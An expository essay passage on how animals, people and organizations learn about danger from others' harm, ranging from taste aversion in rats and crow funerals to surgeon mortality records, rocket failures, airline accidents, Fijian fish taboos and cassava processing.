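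Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers thought it used too many treatments and others too few. In *Cues*, Garcia, McGowan and colleagues (1968) repeated the test with food pellets and four groups of rats, pairing either the size or the flavour of the pellets with either illness or a painful shock. Rats ate less when flavour was paired with illness or size with pain, but the other two pairings had no such effect.

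The rats therefore tended to connect illness with tastes before the experiment began. Gemberling and Domjan (1982) found similar selective learning in rats only one day old, which suggests that much of this tendency is inborn rather than learned from earlier meals.

This prior knowledge makes it much easier to find the cause of an illness. A rat does many things between eating a poison and feeling sick. Garcia's group found that rats could connect a taste with an illness that began more than an hour later, while a shock usually has to follow a signal within seconds for rats to connect the two. If a rat had to suspect every sight and sound of the past few hours, it might need many poisonings to identify the poisonous food, and it might not survive them.

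The same tendency can mislead rats. The sweet water in these experiments was harmless, but the rats blamed it for an illness that X-rays had caused. A wild rat that made this mistake might give up a good food for life.

### Chemicals from injured fish

An injured fish can warn others even if it dies. The biologist Karl von Frisch discovered in the 1930s that minnows become frightened when the water contains chemicals from another minnow's broken skin. Fish can also learn to fear whatever they smell along with these chemicals.

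Mathis and Smith (1993) studied fathead minnows that had never encountered pike, which prey on them. The minnows were frightened by water from pike that had been eating minnows, but not by water from pike that had been eating swordtails, which lack the minnows' alarm chemicals. After smelling the first kind of water, the minnows also feared pike that had eaten swordtails, because they had learned to associate the pike's own smell with the alarm chemicals from the eaten minnows.

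Fish can also learn to react to a smell that doesn't come from a predator. Suboski and colleagues (1990) gave zebra danios, another small fish, alarm chemicals together with morpholine, an artificial chemical. The danios later reacted to morpholine alone, and inexperienced danios learned the reaction by swimming with the trained ones. Fish can therefore learn about a new predator, but they can also learn to fear something harmless that was in the water at the same time as the alarm chemicals.

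Noble and colleagues' simulated rats learned nothing from companions that died away from the nest. Alarm chemicals solve this problem for fish because the chemicals can remain after the victim dies. They are much less useful against a hazard that kills without breaking the skin, such as a poison.

### Crows and their dead

American crows gather noisily around dead crows. In *Wild American crows gather around their dead to learn about danger* (2015), Swift and Marzluff tested whether the birds learn anything from these gatherings. Swift's thesis on the same experiments, *Wild American crows use funerals to learn about danger* (2015), describes the procedure in detail.

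Swift put out food for pairs of crows in and around Seattle until they came for it regularly. A volunteer in a realistic face mask then stood near the food for about half an hour after the crows noticed. In some trials the volunteer held a stuffed crow that looked dead, and in others stood beside a stuffed hawk, with or without a dead crow. The crows scolded in 95% of these 102 trials. They scolded in only two of 12 trials with a masked person alone, and in none of 17 with food alone.

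Over the next three days, crows that had seen one of the dangerous scenes just once took longer to approach the food. More than half also reacted to the same mask a week later, by scolding or refusing to eat, and some still did after six weeks. The New York Times (2015) reported that the crows scolded people in unfamiliar masks significantly less often, so they had not simply become wary of masks in general.

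The crows paid less attention to dead birds of other species. They scolded in 94% of 34 trials with a dead crow, but in only two of five with a dead pigeon. Pigeons seemed to learn nothing from a dead pigeon. In four of six tests they came to the food while the masked person was still holding the body, which crows never did with a dead crow. Five and six tests are too few for precise estimates, but the difference between the species is large.

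This is unusually close to learning from a death, because the crows saw what looked like a dead crow. But they had not seen it die, and the volunteers had done nothing to it. The crows treated whoever was nearby as dangerous, which is reasonable if crows are often killed by predators that stay near the body. If a crow had died after eating a poisonous berry a mile away, the same rule would make the others avoid the wrong place. The experiments did not test whether crows can connect a body with something the dead bird ate.

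### Watching a bird taste something bad

In *Social transmission of avoidance among predators facilitates the spread of novel prey*, Thorogood, Kokko and Mappes (2018) studied what great tits learn from a companion's disgust. They made artificial prey by putting pieces of almond in small paper packets. Packets marked with a cross were hard to see against a floor covered in crosses. Packets marked with a square were about three times as visible, but the almond inside tasted very bitter.

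Fifteen great tits watched a video of another opening a square packet, tasting the almond and wiping its beak vigorously. Fifteen others watched a video that showed both kinds of packet but no bird. Each bird then searched the floor alone until it had eaten 12 of the 48 packets. Birds that had seen the disgusted tit posed a 32.1% lower risk to the square packets than the other birds did.

The informed birds continued to eat fewer square packets than the other group on the second and third days, while both groups improved at about the same rate. Thorogood and colleagues take this as evidence that the birds had learned about the symbol itself. If the video had only made them nervous about conspicuous food, their advantage should have disappeared on the second day, because they had eaten fewer bitter almonds and so had less experience of their own to learn from. The researchers could not identify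 exactly which part of the video taught the birds.

The effect would have saved few birds if one bite of a bitter packet had been fatal. Of the informed birds, 67% chose a safe packet first, compared with 53% of the uninformed birds. About five of the 15 informed birds would therefore have died on their first choice, compared with about seven of the 15 uninformed ones, and a difference of two birds could easily be due to chance. Even the informed birds went on to eat some of the bitter packets, and eating them less often would not have been enough if they were deadly.

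Later work supports the basic result. In *Social learning within and across predator species reduces attacks on novel aposematic prey*, both great tits and blue tits ate less of the bad-tasting prey after watching a bird react to it. Hämäläinen, Hoppitt and colleagues then tested wild birds of both species in an English wood (*Social transmission in the wild can reduce predation pressure on novel prey*, 2021). They offered pairs of differently coloured almonds at three feeding stations, and one colour in each pair tasted bad. Electronic tags recorded the choices of 191 birds.

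The birds learned to avoid each bad colour within eight days. To find out whether they were learning from one another, the researchers worked out which birds usually fed together and used this to estimate how often each bird had seen a companion eat a bad almond. Birds estimated to have seen this more often were less likely to choose the bad colour, even after the analysis allowed for their own experience. It made no difference whether the companion was of the same species. Seeing others eat good almonds had a weaker and less consistent effect. The researchers did not have cameras as in the laboratory, so they could not tell what each bird actually saw, but the birds' social connections explained the pattern better than the assumption that all the birds were equally likely to watch one another.

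### Monkeys, snakes and flowers

PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes* summarizes a 1980 experiment by Mineka, Keir and Price with ten wild-reared and ten laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys. Most of the wild-reared monkeys were very afraid of real and toy snakes, but most of the laboratory-reared ones reacted only mildly. This suggests that monkeys acquire much of their fear of snakes during life, which is relevant to the 2008 comment about agents that start without such a fear.

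Monkeys can learn to fear snakes by watching a frightened monkey. Mineka and Cook found significant fear after a single session. In-Mind's *Origins of Common Fears* reports that monkeys in an earlier study were no less afraid three months later.

Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, asked whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey. They filmed two monkeys reacting with terror to snakes, then edited the same footage so that the monkeys appeared to be reacting to a toy snake in one version and artificial flowers in the other. Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys each watched one version in 12 sessions.

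To test them, the researchers placed food behind a toy snake or some flowers, and recorded how long each monkey took to reach over the object and how disturbed it seemed. Before the films, the monkeys reached quickly over both. Afterwards, those that had seen terror at snakes hesitated and showed fear, but those that had seen the same terror at flowers still reached over the flowers as quickly as over a block of wood. In a second experiment, 20 other monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile in the same way, but not a toy rabbit.

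In an earlier experiment, monkeys learned about as fast when flowers signalled food as when snakes did, so the flowers were not too dull to learn about. The monkeys seem to have been predisposed to learn fear of snakes and crocodiles in particular.

Preparedness makes warnings more effective for dangers that the species' ancestors often met, but it may also make a monkey ignore a warning about something new. The monkeys in the flower group watched a companion's terror 12 times and still reached past the flowers, so the warning would not have protected them if the flowers had been deadly. People may be more flexible. Dubi, Rapee and colleagues (2008) found that toddlers became wary of toy flowers and mushrooms, as well as toy snakes and spiders, after their mothers reacted negatively to them.

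One of the two monkeys in the films had been raised in a laboratory and had learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey in an earlier experiment. It could teach others that fear without ever having been bitten. Warnings can therefore spread far beyond those who have encountered the danger, but mistaken warnings can spread the same way, and the monkeys that pass them on have no evidence to tell which are mistaken.

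### How people learn from someone else's shock

In *Learned Fear of "Unseen" Faces After Pavlovian, Observational, and Instructed Fear*, Olsson and Phelps (2004) compared three ways people can learn that a picture signals danger. Some participants received mild electric shocks when they saw a particular face. Others watched a film of someone else receiving the shocks, and a third group was only told which face to expect shocks with. The researchers measured fear by changes in how much the participants' skin sweated.

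All three groups learned to fear the face when they could see it, including the people who had only been told about the shocks. When the researchers flashed it too briefly for people to notice, only those who had felt or watched the shocks still reacted. Watching somebody suffer therefore seems to work more like personal experience than a verbal warning does, at least for automatic reactions. *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing* describes activity in several of the same brain regions whether people learn by watching or by instruction.

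Sweating in response to a threat doesn't protect people, so it matters whether observing threats also changes what they do. *Social threat learning transfers to decision making in humans* (Lindström, Golkar and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments with a total of 120 people, in which both watching a threat and being told about one strongly influenced later decisions.

In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Impact of Pavlovian Observational Learning on Decision Making*, Kang, Golkar and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 44 people to study how watching someone else receive shocks affects a person's own choices. The participants first watched someone receive shocks after one picture but not another. They then chose between the same two pictures and could receive shocks themselves. The picture that had been dangerous for the other person was also the more dangerous one for half of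 the participants, while the other picture was more dangerous for the rest.

People who had watched others receive shocks chose better at first when what they had seen matched their own situation than when it didn't. The difference shrank in the second half, when the researchers switched which picture was more dangerous. The pattern did not appear among people who had seen the pictures beforehand without watching anyone receive shocks. Watching others therefore helped people whose situation was similar and hindered the rest, who could correct their mistake only because they survived the shocks.

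The influence of a threat learned from others may also be hard to remove. The usual laboratory method for reducing a fear is *extinction*, in which people repeatedly see the feared object and nothing bad happens. Selbing, Sandberg and colleagues, in *The Transfer of Social Threat Learning to Decision Making Is Robust to Extinction*, found that what people had learned from others still affected their choices after extinction. That persistence would be useful if the danger was real and intermittent, but harmful if there had never been any danger.

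People will put up with some inconvenience to avoid a danger they have only seen. Mueller, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans*, showed 89 people online a video in which one of two symbols signalled something unpleasant for another person. The next day, the participants moved through a grid on a screen and had to pass through one of two doors, each marked with one of the symbols. The shortest route took seven steps through the threatening door and eight through the safe one.

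On the first of 20 trials, 52% of people used only the safe door and 31% used only the threatening one. Most of the others tried both. Thirteen people never used the threatening door, so they never found out that nothing would happen there.

### Failure as a teacher

People can learn a lot from another person's shock, but they often learn little from their own mistakes. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019), in *Not Learning From Failure—the Greatest Failure of All*, tested this in five studies with 1,674 people. Participants answered questions with only two possible answers, such as what a strange symbol meant, and then heard whether they were right.

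When a question has only two possible answers, people can work out the correct one whether they are told they were right or wrong. But on a later test, people remembered less when they had been told they were wrong, even when they could earn money for learning. When they watched somebody else answer, they learned as much from that person's failures as from their successes.

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach think that people stop paying attention when they fail because failure hurts their self-esteem. Other people's failures don't have this effect. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2022) replicated the basic result but found that it was weaker when the feedback stated the correct answer. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from the small extra step of working out the answer from the mistake.

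This seems to conflict with taste aversion, which often forms after one bad experience. But food poisoning does more than embarrass a person, as a wrong quiz answer does. It makes the taste itself disgusting, without the person having to reason from the illness to the food. The quiz results are more relevant to someone who made a bad decision and narrowly escaped the consequences than to someone who is violently ill. Researchers have looked for similar effects among surgeons and companies, whose failures matter far more.

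People can learn from others' failures only if they hear about them. In *Hidden Failures* (2020), Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach found that people were less willing to share their failures than their successes, even when the failures contained more information. Many did not realize that a failure could be useful to anyone. Someone who hears only about successes has the same problem as the newcomer who questioned only surviving berry-eaters, except that here the people who failed are still alive and could describe what happened.

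### The hot stove effect

The 13 people who always avoided the threatening door could not discover their mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. A learner that avoids whatever has gone badly gets no further information about it, so it may never correct an unlucky first impression.

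Suppose a forager tries a new kind of berry. Each berry has an 80% chance of gaining the forager one point and a 20% chance of causing mild illness, which loses two points. The average gain is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points per berry. The forager keeps a running total and stops eating these berries for good if the total ever falls below zero.

One forager in five falls ill after the first berry and stops eating them. Others stop later, after a run of bad luck. Because a forager's total can rise by only one point at a time, the chance of never stopping is the average gain divided by the chance of a good berry, which is 0.4/0.8, or one half. The other half of foragers permanently avoid a berry that is good for them on average. If the berry were harmful on average, all foragers would eventually stop eating it.

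If a hundred foragers each ate one berry before anyone decided whether to eat more, the chance of a negative total would be less than one in a thousand. But if they ate one at a time and all stopped as soon as the shared total fell below zero, the chance of giving up would again be one half. Sharing results helps most when people gather enough of them before they act.

A faster learner can do worse than a slower one. In *Predator or provider?*, Goumas, Boogert and colleagues (2022) simulated 500 animals that repeatedly met people, some dangerous, some harmless and some who offered food. An animal could stay or flee, and it learned only if it stayed. Dangerous people reduced its energy but never killed it.

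Each animal starts with a 50% chance of fleeing. One bad encounter raises this to 55% in a slow learner and 95% in a fast one. The slow learner will probably stay again soon and may meet someone with food, while the fast learner will flee from about 20 people, on average, before it stays again. Fast learning worked well when most people were dangerous, but it made animals flee too often when more people offered food than did harm. Animals that could watch one another made this mistake less often, because an animal that had fled could still see others meet people unharmed.

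In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias in risky decision making*, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022) tested whether copying can correct the hot stove effect in people. Their 585 participants chose repeatedly between safe and risky options. A risky option could be better on average but often gave a disappointing result, so many people who learned alone gave it up too soon. Participants in groups could see what others chose, but not how much they earned.

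Toyokawa and Gaissmaier found that a moderate tendency to copy others made people more willing to take favourable risks, even when most people wrongly avoided the risky option and copying the majority might be expected to make matters worse. A few people were usually still choosing the risky option, and their example led some of those who had given up on it to try again. Those who then had better results stayed with it, which gave others more people to copy. Very strong conformity could prevent this recovery by making the group keep repeating the majority's mistake.

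Being with another person can also help people unlearn a fear. In *Shared safety prevents the recovery of learned threat*, Golkar, Espinosa and colleagues had pairs of people learn that something was threatening and then that it was safe. They report that sharing the experience of safety kept the fear from returning.

Copying reduces the hot stove effect by persuading people to retry an option that hurt them, which is dangerous when the option can kill. In Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's experiments, people who tried again and were unlucky only lost some money. If one trial in a thousand were fatal, a group could see a risky option work well for many people before the first death. Survivors who still chose it would encourage others to return to it, while those it had killed would make no more choices for others to copy.

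### From shocks and bitter almonds to death

For ethical reasons, the harms in most of these experiments were mild. According to the supplement to Selbing and colleagues' study, *Transfer of Social Threat Learning to Decision-Making*, participants who asked about the shocks were told to expect discomfort but not pain. Mueller and colleagues' participants received no shocks. The monkeys faced toys, and the great tits ate almonds that tasted bad but did them no lasting harm.

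The researchers also needed living subjects to test afterwards. Their results could understate or overstate how well people learn about fatal hazards from others. People might pay far more attention to a death than to a mild shock. But someone who dies suddenly and alone gives no look of fear or disgust for others to learn from. Observers in a laboratory also usually see the harm within seconds of its cause, which is rare with slow poisons.

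A few experiments have measured actual survival. Shier and Owings (2007) trained young captive prairie dogs to recognize predators before releasing them into the wild. Those trained with an experienced adult present were more likely to be alive a year later than those trained without one. This is good evidence that learning from others can prevent deaths, although the adult may have taught them several useful things at once.

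O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010) used taste aversion to protect northern quolls, small Australian predators that die when they eat poisonous cane toads. They fed captive quolls a dead toad too small to kill them, with a drug that caused nausea. After release, the trained quolls tended to survive longer than untrained ones. Each quoll learned from its own mild illness, and the lesson carried over to toads that could kill it. But the quolls could not have arranged the lesson themselves, because it required people who already knew that the toads were deadly and could choose one small enough to be safe.

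## Records of accidents and food traditions

Researchers can't run fatal experiments to see what others learn from a death, but they can study the records of deaths that hospitals, airlines and space agencies keep. An organization usually outlives the people who die from its mistakes, so it has a chance to learn from those deaths. Researchers can't easily tell from the records whether it did, because surgery and flying also become safer for other reasons, such as better equipment.

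### Heart surgeons

In laboratory studies, people learned more from others' wrong answers than from their own. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, looked for a similar pattern in surgery, where a failure meant a patient died. They studied a kind of heart bypass that surgeons perform on a beating heart. The operation was new in the late 1990s and required skills that the older one, on a stopped heart, did not.

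Their data covered almost every such operation in Massachusetts from October 1999 to September 2009: 6,516 operations by 71 surgeons. About 3% of the patients died in hospital afterwards. For each operation, the researchers counted the surgeon's earlier successes and deaths, and those of other surgeons at the same hospital. They then estimated how each count related to the next patient's risk of dying.

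| Earlier experience | Change in the odds of death for each earlier case | Effect of one standard deviation more experience |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's own deaths | Up 19% | Results 76% worse |
| Surgeon's own successes | Down 0.7% | Results 46% better |
| Colleagues' deaths | Down 3.5% | Results 37.5% better |
| Colleagues' successes | No clear change | No clear change |

To separate learning from other causes, KC and colleagues compared each surgeon's results with that surgeon's own results at other times. They also adjusted for the hospital, the month, and the patient's age and illnesses. Deaths at other hospitals had no clear effect, which counts against the idea that better technology was simply helping everyone.

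They explain the pattern by how people assign blame. A surgeon may attribute the death of their own patient to bad luck or severe illness, but the death of a colleague's patient to something the colleague did. The surgeon then has more reason to study the colleague's case. This explanation fits the results, but hospital records don't show what surgeons thought or which of their colleagues' cases they knew about.

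Surgeons with more successes seemed better able to learn from their own failures. The researchers estimated that another death would start to improve a surgeon's later results only after about 276 successful operations. The average surgeon in the sample performed about 92.

Deaths may also cluster for reasons missing from the records. If a surgeon receives a run of unusually frail patients, one death will tend to follow another even if the surgeon learns everything possible from the first. KC and colleagues found no sign that surgeons with more deaths took on patients with higher recorded risks, but they acknowledge that unrecorded risks could have changed over time.

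### Rockets and banks

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai asked a similar question about organizations that launch rockets. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, they analysed more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They estimated how past successes and past failures each affected the chance that the next launch would fail, and how quickly each effect faded.

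Organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. After one year, they kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. If those rates held, they would have 79% and 12% left after two years.

The researchers illustrate the difference with two space shuttle flights. Foam insulation broke off *Atlantis* during a launch in 2002 and damaged one of its booster rockets, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated very little. In 2003 a foam strike destroyed *Columbia* and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. NASA could have investigated the same hazard after *Atlantis*, before it had killed anyone. Desai advises organizations to analyse small failures and near misses instead of waiting for a major failure (University of Colorado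 Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

Some organizations may stop launching rockets after a bad failure. Those that continue may have had more money or better engineers from the start, so their later success wouldn't all be due to learning.

Banks can learn from other banks' failures. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied whether American commercial banks were more likely to survive after others had failed or nearly failed. Failures and near-failures in a bank's own area helped it more than those elsewhere, whether the troubled institution was another bank or a thrift, a type of savings institution.

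Comparing local with distant failures helps separate the effects of learning from those of general improvements in banking, which should reach every area. But a local failure also removes a competitor, so the remaining banks may gain its customers and survive longer without having learned anything.

### Airlines

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) covers 310 American airlines that had a total of 1,346 accidents and incidents from 1983 to 1997. An accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and an incident is a lesser event that affects or could affect safety. Fatal accidents were too rare to analyse separately, so most of the evidence comes from events that killed nobody.

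The researchers sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured how varied each airline's recent causes were. The measure is the sum of −P × ln P over all the categories, where P is the share of the airline's recent causes in a category. An airline with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores about 0.64. An airline with one mechanical fault, one pilot error and one maintenance error scores about 1.10, because its causes are more varied.

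Airlines whose recent accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents and incidents. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within single events was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, and the same increase in variety across an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer. These are large effects, since the average airline had about four events per 100,000 departures.

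An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how varied causes might help an airline learn from its accidents. One pilot took off without removing ice from the plane. Within a year, a maintenance crew at the same airline forgot to replace some engine covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. The two accidents seemed unrelated until the airline realized that its staff had been hurrying to keep flights on time. If both accidents had involved ice, the airline might have blamed the pilots and stopped investigating.

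Haunschild and Sullivan controlled for each airline's size, age and profits, the severity of its past events, and how much experience the whole industry had. When they excluded events that airlines could do little to prevent, the effect became stronger, as it should if airlines were learning to prevent the rest. But variety may partly be a sign that an airline is already safe, because an airline that has fixed its most common problem will be left with various unrelated ones.

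The evidence that airlines learn from one another is weaker. Airlines with many types of aircraft had fewer accidents and incidents as the industry gained experience, while those with few types showed no improvement. But the researchers measured the industry's experience by total miles flown, not by other airlines' accidents. New technology and stricter regulation could have produced the same result.

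Sometimes an airline receives a warning from another airline but does not act on it. British Airways recommended changes to a part of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in 1995. Air France had not made them when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000.

### Finding learning in random numbers

A common way of measuring learning from failure can show learning where there is none. Suppose a company launches ten rockets, and the fifth and tenth fail by chance. Before the fifth launch, the company has four successes and no failures. Before the sixth, which succeeds, it has four successes and one failure. If a statistical model compares launches with the same number of earlier successes, the extra failure will seem to have helped. The same thing happens after every failure followed by a success.

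*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* describes this problem and tests it on simulated datasets, each with 1,000 trials and a constant 1% chance of failure, so there was nothing to learn. The standard method still usually found a statistically significant benefit from past failures. The running totals of successes and failures also drift in a way that makes the usual significance tests unreliable.

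The paper then applies the method to American liver transplants, counting a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day. Past deaths at a transplant centre seemed to make later patients safer, but the apparent benefit was about twice as large when a computer assigned the deaths at random.

A better method is to count only recent failures and leave out the running total of successes. In data on more than 111,000 transplants from 1989 to 2011, this method showed no direct evidence of learning. The risk of death within a day averaged about 1%, and was about 0.7 percentage points higher if the centre's previous patient had died within a day.

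*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* cites the studies of surgeons, rockets and airlines as using similar methods, but does not reanalyse their data. The problem seems most serious for *Failing to Learn?*, which reported the same pattern that the method finds in random numbers. Haunschild and Sullivan counted only events from the past three years, which avoids an ever-growing total, and their main result concerns the variety of causes.

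This problem can't easily explain why surgeons did worse after their own patients died, because it makes past failures look helpful. The transplant results suggest that deaths cluster, which could explain the surgeons' results without any failure to learn. The apparent benefit from deaths among colleagues' patients is harder to explain away, because that count excludes the surgeon's own cases. But the effect was only weakly significant, so the records give modest support to the idea that surgeons learn from one another's failures.

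### Failures that nobody sees

People who want to learn from other organizations usually study those that still exist. Jerker Denrell, one of the two researchers who named the hot stove effect, argued in 2003 that this can make risky practices look better than they are.

Suppose 500 companies follow a safe practice and each earns 10 million dollars. Another 500 follow a risky practice, and half earn 20 million while the rest earn nothing and close. Both practices earn an average of 10 million. But someone who surveys the companies later finds 500 safe ones earning 10 million and 250 risky ones earning 20 million, so the risky practice seems to earn twice as much.

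If the companies that closed had each lost 10 million instead, the risky practice would earn an average of only 5 million. The visitor would see the same survivors and reach the same conclusion, and interviewing more of them wouldn't help. Like the newcomer in the berry forest, the visitor needs to know how many companies started out.

Knowing about the failed companies only partly solves the problem. Denrell told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly, even when the behaviour was much the same. Chance also affects a company's results, so the failed companies may have acted no differently from the successful ones.

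Accident investigators avoid part of this problem because the law requires airlines to report accidents, including those that destroy the aircraft. They have less information about ordinary flights. If they find that the pilot of a crashed plane was tired, they still need to know how many tired pilots landed safely.

### The TGN1412 trial

A failure can also stay hidden because nobody publishes it. In March 2006, researchers at a private clinic in Northwick Park Hospital, London, gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412 in its first trial in people. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that had caused monkeys no apparent harm.

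All six men became severely ill within hours. The drug had set off a violent immune reaction, and several of their organs began to fail. They all survived after intensive care, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

The British government set up an expert group, led by the scientist Gordon Duff, to work out how to make such trials safer. One researcher told the group about a test from about ten years earlier, in which a single person had also become ill after receiving an antibody treatment that acted on some of the same immune cells. The result had not been published, so the people who planned the TGN1412 trial could not have found it in the scientific literature.

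The earlier result might not have stopped the trial, because the two treatments were not identical and the planners might have given more weight to the monkey results than to one person's illness. But it would have given them a reason to doubt that the monkey results applied to people. Scientists later found that some of the human immune cells that react to TGN1412 carry the drug's target, while the corresponding cells in those monkeys do not, so the drug's safety in the monkeys was poor evidence of its safety in people.

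The expert group recommended better ways to share unpublished results from early trials. It also recommended giving a new drug of this kind to one person first and waiting before treating the next. The clinic had started the men's doses only minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before anyone knew how dangerous it was. If the clinic had waited, it would probably have harmed one man instead of six, and, as with the berry tasters, the researchers would have learned nearly as much.

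### Fish that pregnant women avoid

Communities without written accident records can also develop customs that protect them against poisons. The anthropologists Joseph and Natalie Henrich described an example in *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (2010). In villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, custom forbids pregnant and breastfeeding women to eat certain sea animals, including moray eels, barracuda and sharks.

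These animals can carry ciguatera toxins, which come from microscopic organisms on coral reefs. Small fish eat the organisms and larger fish eat the small ones, so the toxins build up in large predators. A poisonous fish looks and tastes normal, and cooking doesn't make it safe. The toxins cause vomiting, diarrhoea and strange sensations in the skin. They rarely kill adults, but they may harm an unborn child.

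Henrich and Henrich found that the taboos covered the most toxic species in the villagers' diet. They estimated that the taboos reduced a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30% during pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding. Women learned the taboos mainly from their mothers and other relatives, and also from women the community respected for their knowledge.

Many of the women could not explain the taboos. Some said that eating shark would give a baby rough skin or that eating moray eel would give it smelly joints. These explanations are wrong, but a woman who believes them avoids the same fish as one who knows about the toxins.

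This is good evidence that a custom can protect people who misunderstand it, but weaker evidence that the custom arose without anyone understanding it. Villagers often survive fish poisoning and can notice which fish made them ill, so someone may once have advised pregnant women to avoid those fish for that reason. The 30% and 60% figures are estimates of poisonings avoided, not of babies saved by the taboos.

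### Bitter cassava

Cassava is a starchy root from South America that feeds hundreds of millions of people. Its bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. Eating badly prepared roots can make a person sick within hours and can be fatal. Smaller amounts of cyanide may cause no immediate symptoms but can damage the nerves or thyroid if eaten regularly. In konzo, a disease linked to poorly processed cassava and a diet low in protein, people suddenly and permanently lose much of the use of their legs.

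Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon remove most of the poison from cassava in several steps. They scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid before anyone drinks it, and leave the solids for about two more days before baking them. Grating breaks up the cells and starts the reaction that releases cyanide, which washing, waiting and heating then remove.

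In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich imagines a woman who tries to improve on this method. She notices that boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so she drops the other steps. Her family seems well, and she has more time for other work. If they become ill years later, she has little reason to suspect the change in her cooking.

One family's experience may not be enough to show which method is safer. Suppose the shorter method cripples one person in 50 over ten years, while the full method cripples one in 500. A family of six that uses the shorter method has an 89% chance of seeing no cases. But among 5,000 people, the shorter method would cause about 100 cases and the full method about ten. Someone who compared many families could see a difference that most of the families could not.

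A community that knows nothing about this comparison may still keep the full method. Families that follow it will be healthier on average, so they may raise more children or attract more imitators. The general argument that copying others is better when learning for oneself is risky or difficult applies strongly here, because an individual's own trials are dangerous and their results are misleading.

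However, slow poisoning can't fully explain how people invented the method. Bitterness is a rough guide to the amount of poison, and families who prepared very toxic roots badly would have fallen ill the same day. Cooks could have learned several of the steps from these near misses. People may also have adopted some steps because they make cassava easier to store or improve its texture, not because they remove poison.

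A food can spread without the knowledge that makes it safe. Portuguese traders brought cassava to Africa, where it reached many places without the South American methods for preparing it. African communities developed effective ways of soaking, fermenting and drying the roots, but konzo still occurs when drought, war or poverty leads people to shorten the process. In one region of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a new road made it profitable to sell cassava quickly, and researchers linked later outbreaks to families that soaked their roots for less time.

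### Burke and Wills

In 1860, Robert O'Hara Burke led an expedition from Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north. Burke, William Wills, John King and Charles Gray came close to the north coast in February 1861. Gray died on the way back. The other three reached their depot at Cooper Creek in April, hours after the men waiting there had left.

The Yandruwandha, who lived along the creek, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. The explorers later gathered and prepared nardoo themselves. They ate large amounts but grew steadily weaker. Wills wrote in his journal that nardoo satisfied his appetite, although he could hardly move. He and Burke died around the end of June. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived in September.

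In 1994, John Earl and Barry McCleary proposed in *Nature* that nardoo had poisoned the explorers. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and a severe lack of this vitamin causes beriberi, whose symptoms include weakness and loss of control of the legs. Accounts of how the Yandruwandha prepared nardoo differ, but they mixed the flour with water and heated it, which may have made the enzyme less harmful. The explorers had seen that people could live on a diet that included nardoo, but they didn't know which parts of its preparation mattered.

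Nardoo probably made the men's condition worse, but nobody can tell whether they would have lived if they had prepared it properly. Gray died before the expedition began eating nardoo, and Wills had already described the survivors' legs as almost paralysed when they reached the depot. They had walked for months on poor rations, and hunger, cold and a lack of other vitamins could all have contributed to the later deaths. King's recovery doesn't settle the question, because the Yandruwandha gave him fish as well as nardoo.

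### Customs that protect against nothing

Writers often cite cassava and the Fijian taboos because scientists have already confirmed that the dangers are real. This is another way of studying only the successes. To find out how reliable food traditions are in general, researchers would have to list all of a community's food rules and test each one, including those that seem pointless.

Henrich and Henrich compared taboos with the toxicity of different species. They found some taboos that gave no apparent protection, and suggested that ordinary habits of thought had helped these to spread. For example, a person who hears that several strange-looking sea animals are forbidden may easily add another to the list. Useless taboos can also do harm. Elsewhere, customs have discouraged pregnant women from eating eggs, which are usually a good source of protein.

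A custom may also outlast the danger that once justified it. Ciguatera varies from reef to reef and over time. If the fish around an island became safe, pregnant women who followed the taboo wouldn't find out by eating them, but they might learn it from men and other women, who are free to eat the same fish. A taboo that applied to everyone would be much harder to correct.

### Investigating deaths and preserving customs

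Accident investigations look for causes, and knowing a cause can help people prevent new kinds of accidents. The airline that traced its two accidents to pressure to leave on time could also change how its baggage handlers worked, even though they weren't involved in either accident. A rule against eating moray eel doesn't help people judge a new kind of fish unless they know why the eels are dangerous.

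Investigation works best when an obvious disaster follows soon after its cause. When a family poisons itself over several years, there is no single event to investigate. A food tradition can protect people from such a hazard before anyone understands it, provided they copy the whole procedure. But because they don't know which steps matter, they can't safely shorten it or adapt it to a new plant.

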